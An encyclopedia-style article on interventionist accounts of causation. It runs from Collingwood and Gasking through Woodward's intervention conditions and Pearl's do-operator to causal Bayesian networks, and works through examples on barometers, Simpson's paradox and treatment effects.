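# Interventionist accounts of causation and the idea that causes are what support effective interventions

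## What does it mean to say that a cause is a way of changing its effect?

Interventionist accounts of causation, found in philosophy, statistics and computer science, explain causes by what would happen if something changed them from outside. They grew out of an older and simpler idea, that anyone who can change a cause can thereby change its effect. The usual example is a barometer, whose reading falls before a storm but doesn't cause it, since forcing the reading down would not bring on a storm.

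A storm often follows when a barometer's needle drops, because falling air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm. A sailor who sees the needle drop does well to take in sail, but pushing the needle down with a finger would not bring on a storm, and holding it up would not prevent one.

A variable is anything that can take different values, such as the barometer's reading, the air pressure, or whether a storm comes. Two variables are correlated when knowing the value of one changes how probable the values of the other are, as with the reading and the storm. Air pressure is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlated even if neither causes the other. A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, with no loops. The graph for the barometer has one arrow from air pressure to the reading and another from air pressure to the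 storm, but none between the reading and the storm, however strongly they are correlated.

The central claim is that X causes Y when a suitable change to X, made from outside, would change Y. If a huge pump lowered the air pressure along a whole coast, a barometer's needle and the weather would both change, so pressure is a cause of both. No such pump exists, but the claim is about what would happen if the pressure were changed, and most of its defenders do not require that anyone be able to change it.

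*Metaphysics of Causation* (Kistler, 2024) surveys the main other theories of causation. On regularity theories, which descend from David Hume, one event causes another when it comes just before it, in the same place, and events like the second regularly follow events like the first. On probability-raising theories, a cause makes its effect more probable. David Lewis's counterfactual theory starts from the idea that the effect would not have happened without the cause. On process theories, a physical connection must run from cause to effect, as when one billiard ball passes momentum to another. The barometer is a problem for the simplest forms of the regularity and probability-raising theories, because a falling needle comes before the storm and makes a storm more probable without causing it.

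### Handles and recipes

R. G. Collingwood, a British philosopher of history, gave an early statement of the handle idea in *On the So-Called Idea of Causation*, a 1938 paper he reworked for *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940). He thought the word "cause" had three senses. In the oldest, causing people to act means giving them a motive. In the theoretical sciences, a cause guarantees its effect without any further conditions, a notion Collingwood found incoherent. The third sense belongs to practical sciences such as medicine and engineering, where a cause is something we can produce or prevent, and thereby produce or prevent something else. On this view, the claim that mosquito bites cause malaria includes the claim that preventing the bites prevents the disease.

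Collingwood concluded from this that causes differ from person to person. Kronfeldner (2014), in *How norms make causes*, retells Collingwood's example of a car that stops on a hill because a high-tension cable has come loose. The slope and the cable both make a difference, but the driver can only do something about the cable, so for the driver the cable is the cause. An illness that nobody can treat or prevent would have no cause in this sense, but Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, objects that doctors do identify genetic causes of diseases they cannot treat. Collingwood himself advised people to drop the word "cause" here and speak of means and ends.

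Douglas Gasking's paper *Causation and Recipes* (1955) kept the link to practice but dropped the relativity to persons. Gasking mainly wanted to explain what makes one thing the cause and the other the effect. Iron at 1,000 °C glows, and the heat and the glow arrive together, so timing cannot settle which causes the other. Gasking answered that people have a general technique for making things hot, which is to put them on a fire, and that the same technique makes iron glow. They have no general technique for making things glow, so he concluded that the heat causes the glow.

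Gasking's proposal is ingenious, but it does not work as it stands. Strandin put its conditions into logical form and found that they require every cause to have a general technique for producing it and every effect to lack one. Nothing could then be both an effect and a cause, so there would be no causal chains. Gasking's other idea has held up better. He allowed the melting of polar ice in a remote geological epoch to count as a cause of rising seas, even though nobody melted it, because people can produce events of that sort.

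In *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright proposed that p causes q if and only if people could bring about q by doing p, or could remove or prevent q by suppressing p. To answer the objection that "bringing about" just means causing, he distinguished the result of an action from its consequences. When someone opens a window and the room cools, the result is that the window is open. This result is logically connected to the action, because if the window is still shut, nobody has opened it. The cooling is a consequence, and only the link between the open window and the cooler room is causal.

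Von Wright also thought that people get the idea of what would have happened otherwise from their own agency. Someone who pushes a window open assumes that it would have stayed shut if they had not pushed it. Von Wright did not conclude that causes exist only where people act, since an open window cools the room whether a person or the wind opened it.

### Cartwright's insurance letter

Collingwood, Gasking and von Wright all used action to explain causation. In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, Cartwright (1979) argued in the other direction, from facts about which actions work to the existence of causal laws. Cartwright began with a letter from an insurance company for college teachers. The company's customers live longer, on average, than those of commercial insurers, but it admitted that owning one of its life policies would not make Cartwright live longer. Unlike giving up smoking,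 buying the policy is not an effective strategy for living longer. Cartwright took this difference to be objective, just as it was a fact, discovered by canal builders in Central America, that spraying oil on swamps checks malaria and burying contaminated blankets does not.

Could laws of association, which state only how often things occur together, account for the difference? Cartwright's argument that they cannot begins with smoking. Suppose that smoking causes heart disease, that exercise prevents it more strongly, and that smokers happen to exercise a great deal. To put invented numbers on the case, let half of the population smoke, and let nine in ten smokers exercise but only one in ten non-smokers. The rates of heart disease might then be these:

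| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| People who exercise | 10% | 5% |
| People who do not exercise | 30% | 20% |
| Everyone | 12% | 18.5% |

Smoking goes with more heart disease among people who exercise, and with more among people who do not, yet with less in the population as a whole. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Cartwright's remedy was to compare only people who are alike in all the other causes of the effect. Let K stand for one combination of those other causes, such as "exercises", and let P(E | C, K) be the probability of E given both C and K. Then

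C causes E if and only if P(E | C, K) > P(E | K) for every combination K.

The combinations leave out anything that C itself brings about, since holding fixed a step on the way from C to E would hide the influence of C. (Cartwright added refinements for effects that are certain to happen anyway.) A matching condition covers action. S is an effective strategy for a goal G if and only if

Σ P(G | S, K) × P(K) > Σ P(G | K) × P(K),

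where the sums run over all the combinations K that the situation leaves open. The weights P(K) do the work here. Each combination counts according to how common it is in the population, and it makes no difference how common it is among people who already do S. Half of the people in the example exercise, so the left-hand side for smoking and heart disease is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30%, or 20%. The right-hand side is the overall rate, 15.25%. As a strategy for getting heart disease, smoking works, though smokers in this population have less of it.

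An investigator can estimate every probability in the formula from ordinary data, but cannot learn from those data which factors to hold fixed. Cartwright illustrated this with graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a higher rejection rate than men overall but did about as well as men, or better, in most of the 85 departments. Women had tended to apply to departments that reject most applicants. Dividing the applicants by department seems to clear the university of discrimination, but dividing them by skill at roller skating would not, even if it reversed the figures in the same way, because roller skating has no influence on admission.

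The example is less tidy than Cartwright made it. If being a woman influences which department a person applies to, then department lies on a route from sex to rejection, and Cartwright's own rule excludes such factors from the list. But this objection relies on a claim about what causes what, so it rather supports the main point that one must already know some causes to tell good strategies from bad ones. Cartwright accepted that the condition for causation therefore mentions causes on both sides and cannot be a definition. Two worlds could even have all the same laws of association but different causal laws. Followers of Hume dislike that result, and Hoefer (2003), in *Humean Effective Strategies*, answered Cartwright by defending a Humean view of objective probabilities.

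### The agency theory and what replaced it

Peter Menzies and Huw Price wanted the definition that Cartwright had given up on. Their 1993 agency theory explains causation in terms of agency, which it takes to be more basic. On this theory, when A and B are separate events, A causes B if and only if a free agent could effectively achieve B by making A happen.

To measure effectiveness, they introduced agent probabilities. The agent probability of B given A is the probability that B would hold if one chose to realize A, where A begins with that free choice and has no earlier history. A causes B when this is higher than the plain probability of B. When the two are equal, the apparent cause is spurious. Suppose that storms come on one day in ten, but on six in ten of the days when the barometer is low. If somebody freely sets the needle low, its position no longer depends on the air pressure,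 so the probability of a storm is still one in ten and the low reading is a spurious cause.

Menzies and Price thought that this avoided circularity because everyone has, from an early age, direct experience of doing one thing and thereby achieving another, and this experience requires no concept of causation. They recognized that people can't manipulate many causes, such as the friction between continental plates that caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. They replied that people may still call the friction a cause because the situation resembles others that agents can manipulate, such as seismologists' simulations, and that the resemblance lies in intrinsic features that are not themselves causal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, this claim about intrinsic features is wrong. A small model can look very like a fault line and still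 mislead, because processes that hardly matter in the laboratory become important at the scale of a continent. A model resembles the earthquake in the right way only if the same causal processes are at work in both.

The appeal to free action runs into problems even where people can act. An experimenter might look up the air pressure and freely set a barometer's needle to match it. The needle would still predict storms without causing them. Or a doctor might freely give patients a useless drug, and they might recover because receiving treatment cheers them up. The drug and the recovery would remain correlated even though the doctor acted freely. To judge either case, one has to know where the change came from and by which routes it could reach the effect, not how free the act was.

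An intervention is a change to one variable, made from outside, that can affect a second variable only through the first. The exact conditions take some care to state, but none of them refers to a person, so a randomizing device or an accident of nature can also produce an intervention. Woodward (2014), in *From Handles to Interventions*, connects the idea with Mendelian randomization, in which epidemiologists treat the chance inheritance of gene variants as a natural experiment.

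Three books gave this notion its present standing. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines used it in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), a book on inferring causal graphs from data, and deliberately left open how to define causation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formally defined a causal effect in terms of an intervention in *Causality* (2000). James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) developed the notion into a philosophical theory of what causal claims mean. Because an intervention is itself a causal process, Woodward did not claim to reduce causation to anything else, and critics have called the theory circular for that reason.

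Experimenters already thought of causes as ways of changing their effects. Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell wrote in their influential 1979 textbook on experimental design, "Causation implies that by varying one factor I can make another vary." It doesn't trouble experimenters that "varying" is itself a causal word, but philosophers commonly objected that manipulation theories are circular. They also objected that these theories tie causation too closely to human beings, since the moon raised tides long before there was anyone to manipulate anything.

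The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces much of the disagreement to a difference in aims. Von Wright, and later Menzies and Price, set out to explain causation in non-causal terms, and their critics reasonably judged them by that aim. Statisticians wanted to know what a causal claim commits one to and how it bears on probabilities and experiments, so they could use a causal notion of manipulation. The newer theories adopt the statisticians' more modest aim, and because they don't try to reduce causation to something non-causal, they can also do without the human agent.

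The idea has been influential in epidemiology. Pearce and Lawlor (2017), in *Causal inference*, write that Pearl's work has had a "profound effect" on the field's theory and practice. But a year earlier, Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, were concerned about a related approach, which compares the outcomes that would follow from different treatments. They accepted that it is useful for particular problems, but feared that the discipline could suffer if a restricted version of it became the only way to reason about causes.

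## What counts as an intervention?

Some free acts are not interventions, such as an experimenter setting a barometer's needle to match the air pressure, or a doctor giving patients a useless drug that cheers them up. A defender of the agency theory might add the requirement that the free act be uncorrelated with anything else that would move the needle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of Price's remarks suggest this requirement.

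The addition solves the barometer case but not the drug case. Even if the doctor drew lots to decide who got the drug, so that the choice had nothing to do with how ill patients were, being treated would still cheer up those who got it, which might speed their recovery.

### Woodward's four conditions

Woodward's conditions deal with both cases. Let I be whatever changes X, such as a hand on the needle or a doctor's decision. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

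- M1: I is the only cause of X. The usual causes of X lose their influence on it while the intervention lasts. Someone who merely leans on the needle, so that the air pressure moves it as well, breaks this condition, and the reading will still rise and fall with the weather.
- M2: I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. This rules out the placebo effect, where handing over a pill speeds recovery whatever the pill contains.
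- M3: Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The experimenter who checks the air pressure breaks this condition, because the pressure influences both the choice and the storm.
- M4: When I occurs, the other causes of Y keep the values they had, except for those on the route from I through X to Y. This is useful against coincidences. If a clinic happens to introduce a drug in the week that a flu epidemic ends, its patients will do better afterwards, even though the drug did not end the epidemic and nothing caused both events.

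Because the conditions mention both X and Y, an act can be an intervention with respect to one effect but not another. Giving people a pill might be an intervention on a drug with respect to a liver enzyme that mood does not affect, but not with respect to reported pain, which mood may affect. The conditions use the word "cause", but they do not require anyone to know in advance whether X causes Y.

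Randomized trials come close to meeting all four conditions. Age influences how people respond to almost any drug, and outside a trial it may also influence who takes the drug. In a trial, a coin toss decides who gets it. The philosophers Eberhardt and Scheines explain in *Interventions and Causal Inference* that this makes treatment independent of age and of every other cause of the outcome, including those nobody has thought to measure. Patients can still feel better just because they are being treated, so trials also need dummy pills that look like the drug.

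Real trials fall a little short of an ideal intervention. Some patients forget or refuse their pills, so the coin is not the only cause of who takes the drug. The independence that Eberhardt and Scheines describe holds for the population as a whole, but in a trial with forty patients, the treated group may be younger by chance.

### Replacing an equation

Pearl's definition begins with a system of equations, one for each variable. The equation for X has the form X = F(PA, U), where PA stands for the direct causes of X that the model includes and U for everything it leaves out. Each equation represents a mechanism that one could disrupt without disrupting the others. To intervene on X is to replace its equation with X = x and leave the other equations unchanged. This removes every arrow into X from the causal graph.

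Pearl writes do(X = x) for this operation, to distinguish setting X to x from observing that X is x. In the earlier barometer example, the probability of a storm given a low reading is 0.6. The probability of a storm given do(reading = low) is only 0.1, the overall rate of storms, because the operation erases the arrow from air pressure to the reading. Researchers can use causal Bayesian networks to calculate such probabilities for much larger systems.

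The two definitions usually identify the same variables as causes, but they place different requirements on interventions. Pearl's is a setting intervention, which gives X a new value without any need to explain how. Woodward's conditions describe a process that changes X, which raises the question of whether such a process must be possible. Pearl also requires an intervention on X to leave intact any mechanism linking X to Y, while Woodward's conditions do not mention that mechanism.

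Pearl's and Woodward's approaches also measure effects differently. Suppose Y = 2X + U and U is 5. Setting X to 3 makes Y equal to 11, and Pearl counts all 11 as the causal effect of X = 3, although 5 of it comes from other causes. For Woodward, the effect is the difference in Y between two interventions, so moving X from 2 to 3 has an effect of 2. If the equation were nonlinear, that difference could vary with the values of the other causes, and one would have to state the circumstances in which it holds.

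Woodward's conditions for an intervention have the direction from cause to effect built into them. Just plugging in a number and working out the rest is not an intervention, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* point out, such a calculation can also be run backwards in time. From a different state of the universe today, physicists might calculate a different state yesterday, but they wouldn't conclude that today causes yesterday.

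### Soft interventions

Both definitions require an intervention to cut X off from its usual causes, which is often impossible or unethical. Researchers who want to know whether income affects health could in principle assign incomes at random, but this would be very expensive and would leave some people without enough to live on. They could instead give randomly chosen people an extra $10,000 a year. Those people's incomes would still depend on their education and their parents' wealth, but would be higher than before.

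The payment is a soft intervention, an outside influence that shifts a variable without cutting it off from its usual causes. Eberhardt and Scheines express the difference between hard and soft interventions in probabilities. A hard intervention replaces P(X | direct causes of X) with P(X | I), so that X depends only on I, while a soft one replaces it with P(X | direct causes of X, I), so that X still depends on its usual causes too. They cite an argument that only soft interventions are possible on beliefs, since a belief unconnected to a person's earlier beliefs and experiences would hardly be that person's.

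Soft interventions leave confounding in place. Social background still influences both income and health during the experiment, so the correlation between them remains hard to interpret. But social background does not influence who receives the payment, so researchers can compare the health of people who received it with that of people who did not.

Leaving the old causes in place can even be an advantage. A hard intervention on a variable removes the arrows into it, including any the experimenter may be trying to find. Eberhardt and Scheines calculated how many experiments it takes to discover a whole causal graph, assuming that the graph has no loops and that no common causes are missing from the data. With eight variables, it can take seven experiments of either kind if each experiment intervenes on only one variable. If experimenters can intervene on several variables at once, four experiments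 are enough with hard interventions, and one is enough with soft interventions. That single experiment needs a larger sample, however, because it relies on more statistical tests.

### Effects that cancel out

A randomized experiment on X measures its total effect on Y, by all routes together. This can be misleading when the routes work against each other, as in a model with these two equations:

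Z = 2X

Y = −6X + 3Z

X affects Y directly and also by way of Z. Three experiments on this model give different results:

| What the experimenter does | Change in Z | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Raises X by 1 | +2 | 0 |
| Raises X by 1 and holds Z fixed | 0 | −6 |
| Leaves X alone and raises Z by 2 | +2 | +6 |

When X goes up by 1, the direct route lowers Y by 6 and the route through Z raises it by 6, so Y doesn't change. For Woodward, whether X causes Y depends on which meaning of "cause" is used. X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X alone changes Y, so X is not a total cause in this model. X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while further interventions hold all the other variables in the model fixed. X is a direct cause here, since Y falls by 6 when Z is held fixed. A contributing cause influences Y along some particular route, whatever happens on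 the others. X contributes to Y both directly and through Z.

Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. If someone discovered a chemical that carried all of X's direct influence on Y and added it to the model, X would no longer be a direct cause of Y, though nothing in the world would have changed.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 0. This fits every observation that the original equations fit, but it leaves out the fact that an intervention on Z would change Y. Different sets of equations can therefore fit all the same data but imply different causal relations.

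The route through Z is harder to isolate than the direct one. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, notes that holding variables fixed can't block a direct route, because it has no intermediate variables. Pearl's solution was to leave X unchanged and give Z the value it would have had if X had changed, as in the last row of the table.

In this model, the value at which the experimenter holds Z doesn't matter, but in others it does. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain treatment, which helps the patient only in combination with aspirin. The treatment does nothing if the patient's aspirin stays at zero, its untreated level, but works if it stays at a full dose. Woodward's definition requires a difference at at least one of these levels, so the treatment counts as a direct cause of recovery.

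The philosopher Germund Hesslow described a medical case of this kind in 1976. Birth control pills may cause thrombosis (blood clots in the veins), but they also prevent pregnancy, which makes thrombosis more likely. Here the direct effect is the harmful one, so the signs are the reverse of those in the equations above. If the two effects were exactly equal, the pills would make no overall difference to thrombosis in a trial of the general population. They would still raise the risk for a woman who was not going to become pregnant anyway.

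The effects cancel exactly only by coincidence. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) gives the general form of the case as Z = αX and Y = βZ − γX, where cancelling requires γ = αβ. But if γ were only close to αβ, most of the harm would still be hidden.

Which kind of effect matters depends on the decision. A health service deciding whether to offer the pill might need to know its total effect, while a doctor advising a particular woman might need to know the direct one. Pearl finds the same distinction in discrimination law. An American appeals court held in 1996 that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and everything else been the same. The court was asking about the direct effect of race, which excludes any effect race might have on hiring through applicants' qualifications.

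### Invariance

Hesslow's pill example also shows that some causal relationships are more stable than others. Pearl regards the direct effect on thrombosis as a stable biological relationship that does not depend on how likely a woman is to become pregnant. The total effect does depend on that likelihood, so it can differ between married and single women, or between countries. Suppose a social change halves the influence of X on Z in the numerical model, so that Z = X. Raising X by 1 now lowers Y by 3 instead of leaving it unchanged, but the direct effect is still −6.

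Woodward calls a relationship between X and Y invariant if it continues to hold when interventions change X. The correlation between barometer readings and storms may hold for centuries, but it is not invariant, because it fails when somebody moves the needle by hand. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it, and this relationship is invariant as people add weights, until the load is heavy enough to deform the spring permanently.

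The relationship is still causal even though the spring eventually fails. Woodward argues that a generalization can be invariant within a certain domain and have exceptions outside it, and that invariance, unlike being a law of nature, comes in degrees. This suits biology and economics, where researchers know of few laws without exceptions but many relationships that hold under a limited range of interventions. It also explains why an exception need not refute a causal claim. Someone planning an intervention needs to know how wide the range is and whether the intervention falls inside it.

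### Single events

The claim that smoking causes lung cancer is about variables, and it does not settle whether Jones's smoking caused Jones's cancer. For single events, lawyers often use the but-for test, checking whether the harm would have happened without the act. The test fails when there is a backup. Suppose one gunman shoots and kills a victim, while a second would have shot if the first had not. The victim would have died anyway, yet the first gunman's shot was plainly the cause of death.

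Interventionists handle this case with two interventions. One keeps the second gunman from shooting, since he didn't actually shoot. The other changes whether the first gunman shoots, and the victim now dies if he shoots and lives if he doesn't. Geneticists do the same when they suspect that one set of genes is a backup for another. They keep the backup genes switched off, switch the main ones on and off, and watch whether the trait changes.

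The most prominent definition along these lines comes from Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass 2025) illustrates it with an example from Lewis. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. On the Halpern–Pearl definition, Suzy's throw is a cause because the bottle would have survived without it if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the intact bottle.

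The same reasoning does not make Billy's throw a cause. It would if one could hold fixed that Suzy's rock missed, but the definition allows other variables to be held only at their actual values, and her rock hit. A cause must also contain nothing superfluous, so Suzy's throw together with the colour of her shirt does not count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, definitions of this type handle many but not all of the standard puzzle cases about single events.

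### How this differs from Lewis's theory

Lewis also explained causes by what would have happened otherwise. To judge what would have happened if the barometer's needle had stood high, Lewis considered the possible worlds most similar to ours in which it does stand high. Similarity depends most on avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature, then on matching the actual facts over as large a region of space and time as possible, and then on avoiding small, local violations. The most similar world is therefore usually one that matches ours until a "small miracle" lifts the needle.

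In that world the air pressure is still low and the storm still comes, as we would also expect after an intervention on the needle. Neither theory allows us to reason backwards from the high needle to a high pressure, which philosophers call backtracking. Woodward, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, suggests that Lewis's rather arbitrary-looking ranking works as well as it does because it roughly picks out the relationships that survive interventions. But Lewis hoped to explain causation in noncausal terms, and an intervention can't be described in such terms.

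The theories also differ in their logic. Suppose that Y equals 3 if and only if X is 1.5, and that X is in fact 1.5. Lewis's theory implies that if X were between 1 and 3, Y would be 3, because no other world is as similar to the actual world as the actual world itself, a principle called strong centering. The interventionist reading implies that this counterfactual is false, because most ways of setting X between 1 and 3 would give Y some other value. The interventionist reading is more useful for controlling Y, since someone who aimed only to get X between 1 and 3 would usually fail to make Y equal 3.

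Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, worked out the logic in detail and found that it breaks modus ponens, the familiar rule that lets us infer "B" from "if A, then B" and "A". For example, a captain signals, a rifleman fires because of the signal, and a prisoner dies. On the interventionist reading, it is true that if the rifleman had fired, then the prisoner would have died even if the captain had not signalled, because setting the rifleman to fire cuts the link with the captain. The rifleman did fire. But it does not follow that the prisoner would have died without the signal, since the rifleman would then have held fire. The rule fails only when B is itself an "if" statement, so ordinary causal reasoning is unaffected.

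Briggs's system also treats "or" differently from Lewis's. On Lewis's account, it may well be true that if Ann took aspirin or arsenic, her headache would go and she would be fine, because a world in which she takes aspirin is more like ours than one in which she takes arsenic. In Briggs's system this is false, because the claim has to hold for arsenic too. Most philosophers reject the general rule behind this verdict, as Briggs acknowledged.

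Alexander Reutlinger (2012) and Luke Glynn (2013) both proposed replacing interventions with Lewis's miracles, and Glynn hoped that this would remove the circularity. Woodward replied, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, that without causal information it is unclear where to put the miracles.

*A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) supplies that information directly by describing each possible world with a list of facts and a list of causal rules. One world is at least as close to ours as another if it keeps every rule the other keeps and changes no fact the other leaves unchanged. A small miracle is a minimal change to the list of rules. The bottle survives in some of the closest worlds where Suzy does not throw, because the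 rule that would have made Billy's rock hit has failed in them, but it still breaks in the closest world where Billy does not throw.

Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues proved that, for causal graphs without loops, this method always agrees with Halpern's definition of a cause. So a definition of single-event causation doesn't need to refer to interventions. This method still relies on causal knowledge, though, because the lists of rules contain it.

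Halpern and Pass went further and removed the causal model from the definition. They propose that A is a cause of B if both are true, A contains nothing superfluous, and there is some true condition C such that B would have been false if A had been false and C had still held. In the bottle case, C is the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. The definition works with any theory of what would have happened otherwise, including theories that allow backtracking. If the closest world in which Billy does not throw is one in which neither child wanted to throw, then Billy's throw becomes a cause of the broken bottle after all.

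If C can be any true statement, one can always choose "either A is true or B is false", and then every truth is a cause of every other. Halpern and Pass therefore limit C, and the exact limits affect what counts as a cause. In their example, Bob runs away from a ticking bomb that a secret 100-digit code would have defused. On the Halpern–Pearl definition, running away caused the explosion, because Bob could have stayed and entered the right code. On the new definition, if C can only state the values of variables, whether running away was a cause depends on which code Bob would have entered, so he is not to blame for running if he did not know the code. Halpern and Pass find this more reasonable, but they concede that the Halpern–Pearl definition arguably does better with a one-digit code.

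## How does a causal Bayesian network predict what an intervention will do?

A causal Bayesian network is a model for answering questions about interventions whose effects are hard to predict, such as how many more patients would recover if doctors gave everyone a drug that they now give mainly to the very ill. It consists of a causal graph and, for each variable, a rule that specifies the probability of each value for every combination of values of its direct causes. A variable with no direct causes in the graph has a fixed probability for each value.

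The probability of any complete state of the system is the product of these rules. For n variables,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | direct causes of X₁) × … × P(xₙ | direct causes of Xₙ).

For the barometer, this becomes

P(pressure, reading, storm) = P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(storm | pressure).

The last factor leaves out the reading, which is correct only if, among days with the same air pressure, the reading is unrelated to whether a storm comes. In general, the product formula assumes the causal Markov condition: given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything it does not affect. *A new proposal how to handle counterexamples to Markov causation* (Gebharter and Retzlaff, 2018) traces the basic idea to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach in 1956. The condition is plausible only if the graph includes every common cause of its variables. If the graph left out air pressure,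 the reading and the storm would be correlated with nothing in the graph to explain why.

The condition also keeps large models manageable. A full table of probabilities for twenty yes-or-no variables has over a million entries, but a network needs at most eighty numbers if no variable has more than two direct causes.

### The deletion rule

Suppose someone sets X to x from outside the system. The old rule for X no longer determines its value, so we delete its factor from the product and replace X with x in the remaining factors. For the barometer, do(reading = low) leaves P(pressure) × P(storm | pressure), so the intervention doesn't change the probability of a storm.

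This is the probabilistic counterpart of Pearl's replacement of an equation with X = x. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) define interventions more broadly as replacing the rules for one or more variables, which includes soft interventions.

The justification for keeping the other factors is modularity, the assumption that one causal mechanism can be changed while the others stay as they are. Probability theory does not guarantee this. If doctors started treating everyone, the wards might fill up, leaving nurses less time for each patient. Recovery rates among the treated would then fall, and a prediction based on the old rates would be too high.

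### A worked example

Suppose that half of the patients with some disease are severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases but only 20% of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 50% recover with treatment and 30% without it. Among mild cases, the figures are 90% and 70%. Let Z be severity, X treatment and Y recovery. Severity influences both treatment and recovery, and treatment influences recovery, so

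P(z, x, y) = P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z).

The probability that a patient is severely ill, gets the treatment and recovers is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.2. Out of 1,000 patients, that is 200. The same calculation for the other groups gives this table:

| | Patients | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 90 | 90% |
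| Mild, untreated | 400 | 280 | 70% |

Of the 500 treated patients, 290 (58%) recover, and of the 500 untreated patients, 310 (62%) recover. Someone who saw only these rates might conclude that the treatment does slight harm.

To predict what would happen if every patient got the treatment, we delete the factor P(x | z), which describes how doctors decide whom to treat. All 500 severe cases now get the treatment and 250 of them recover, as do 450 of the 500 mild cases, for a recovery rate of 70%. If nobody got the treatment, 150 severe and 350 mild cases would recover, for a rate of 50%. The treatment therefore raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points, even though treated patients have a recovery rate 4 points lower than untreated ones when doctors choose whom to treat.

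The sign changes because severely ill patients are more likely to be treated. Treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 points at either level of severity, and severe illness lowers it by 40 points with or without treatment. Severe cases make up 80% of the treated group but only 20% of the untreated group. This 60-point difference lowers the treated group's recovery rate by 60% of 40 points, or 24 points, relative to the untreated group's. After the 20-point gain from treatment, the treated group's rate is still 4 points lower.

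The general formula comes from the same steps. Deleting P(x | z) leaves P(z) × P(y | x, z), and adding this up over the values of Z gives the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z).

The ordinary conditional probability, which describes patients whom the doctors chose to treat, is

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z | x).

The adjustment formula and the conditional probability differ only in their weights. For treated patients, the adjustment formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70, while the conditional probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.58. The adjustment formula uses the same weights as Cartwright's condition for an effective strategy, and a causal graph, if it is right, shows which factors to hold fixed. Adjusting for the direct causes of X is always enough, as Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner prove in *Position* (2025), a paper on whether causal inference needs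 its own tools.

Their proof divides the original product by P(x | direct causes of X). In the example, this means counting each treated severe case 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each treated mild case 1/0.2 = 5 times. The 200 recoveries among treated severe cases then count as 250, and the 90 among treated mild cases count as 450, again giving 700 in 1,000. The method fails if doctors treat every severe case, because that leaves no untreated severe cases to count.

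Even when nobody has recorded the direct causes of X, Pearl's do-calculus can yield a formula for the effect of intervening on X that uses only the recorded variables, whenever the graph allows one. The do-calculus is a set of three rules derived from the product formula and the deletion rule.

If a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, P(z | x) equals P(z), so the two formulas agree and no adjustment is needed. The recovery rates in a large trial on these patients should therefore be about 70% and 50%. A biased coin would give the same two rates because it changes only the sizes of the groups.

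### The same correlations, different predictions

These predictions depend on the direction of the arrow between severity and treatment. Suppose doctors toss a coin to decide who gets the treatment and record severity a week later, and the table comes out the same. The arrow now runs from treatment to severity. Since X has no direct causes, deleting its factor leaves the recovery rates at 58% with treatment and 62% without. On balance the treatment does slight harm, because it makes many patients severely ill. Adjusting for severity would now be a mistake, because it would hide this harm.

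Linear equations can show the same ambiguity, as in an example from Jørgensen and colleagues. Two normally distributed variables, A and B, both average 0. Their variances are 1 and 2, and their covariance is 1. Two models fit these facts perfectly:

| | A causes B | B causes A |
|---|---|---|
| Equation for A | A = N₁ | A = B/2 + M₂ |
| Equation for B | B = A + N₂ | B = M₁ |
| Average of A after do(B = 5) | 0 | 2.5 |

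The N's and M's stand for independent outside influences. N₁ and N₂ have variance 1, M₁ has variance 2 and M₂ has variance ½. No amount of observational data would give researchers a reason to prefer either model, so learning a graph from such data requires further assumptions. A single experiment could decide between the two models, provided that the experimenter set only B.

Substituting one equation into another can also hide a causal relation, as it did in the model where two effects cancelled out. When the equations include outside influences, though, the substitution leaves a trace. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with numbers put in for the coefficients, the original equations are

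S = 2R + U

T = R + 3S + V,

where U and V are error terms, which stand for independent outside influences. Substituting the equation for S into the equation for T gives T = 7R + W, where W = 3U + V. The rewritten model no longer implies that an intervention on S would change T, but W contains U. A modeller who accepted the causal Markov condition would have to suppose that some hidden common cause linked S and T. The two models of A and B contain no such trace.

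Equations like these, called structural equations, also carry more information than a network. Among severe cases, 50% recover with treatment and 30% without, but these rates don't determine the chance that a severely ill patient who got no treatment and did not recover would have recovered with it. Such a patient belongs to the 70% who do not recover without treatment. If the treatment harms nobody, it helps 20% of severe cases, all from that 70%, so the chance is 20/70, or 29%. If it instead harms everyone who would have recovered without it, the 50% who recover with treatment all come from that 70%, and the chance is 50/70, or 71%.

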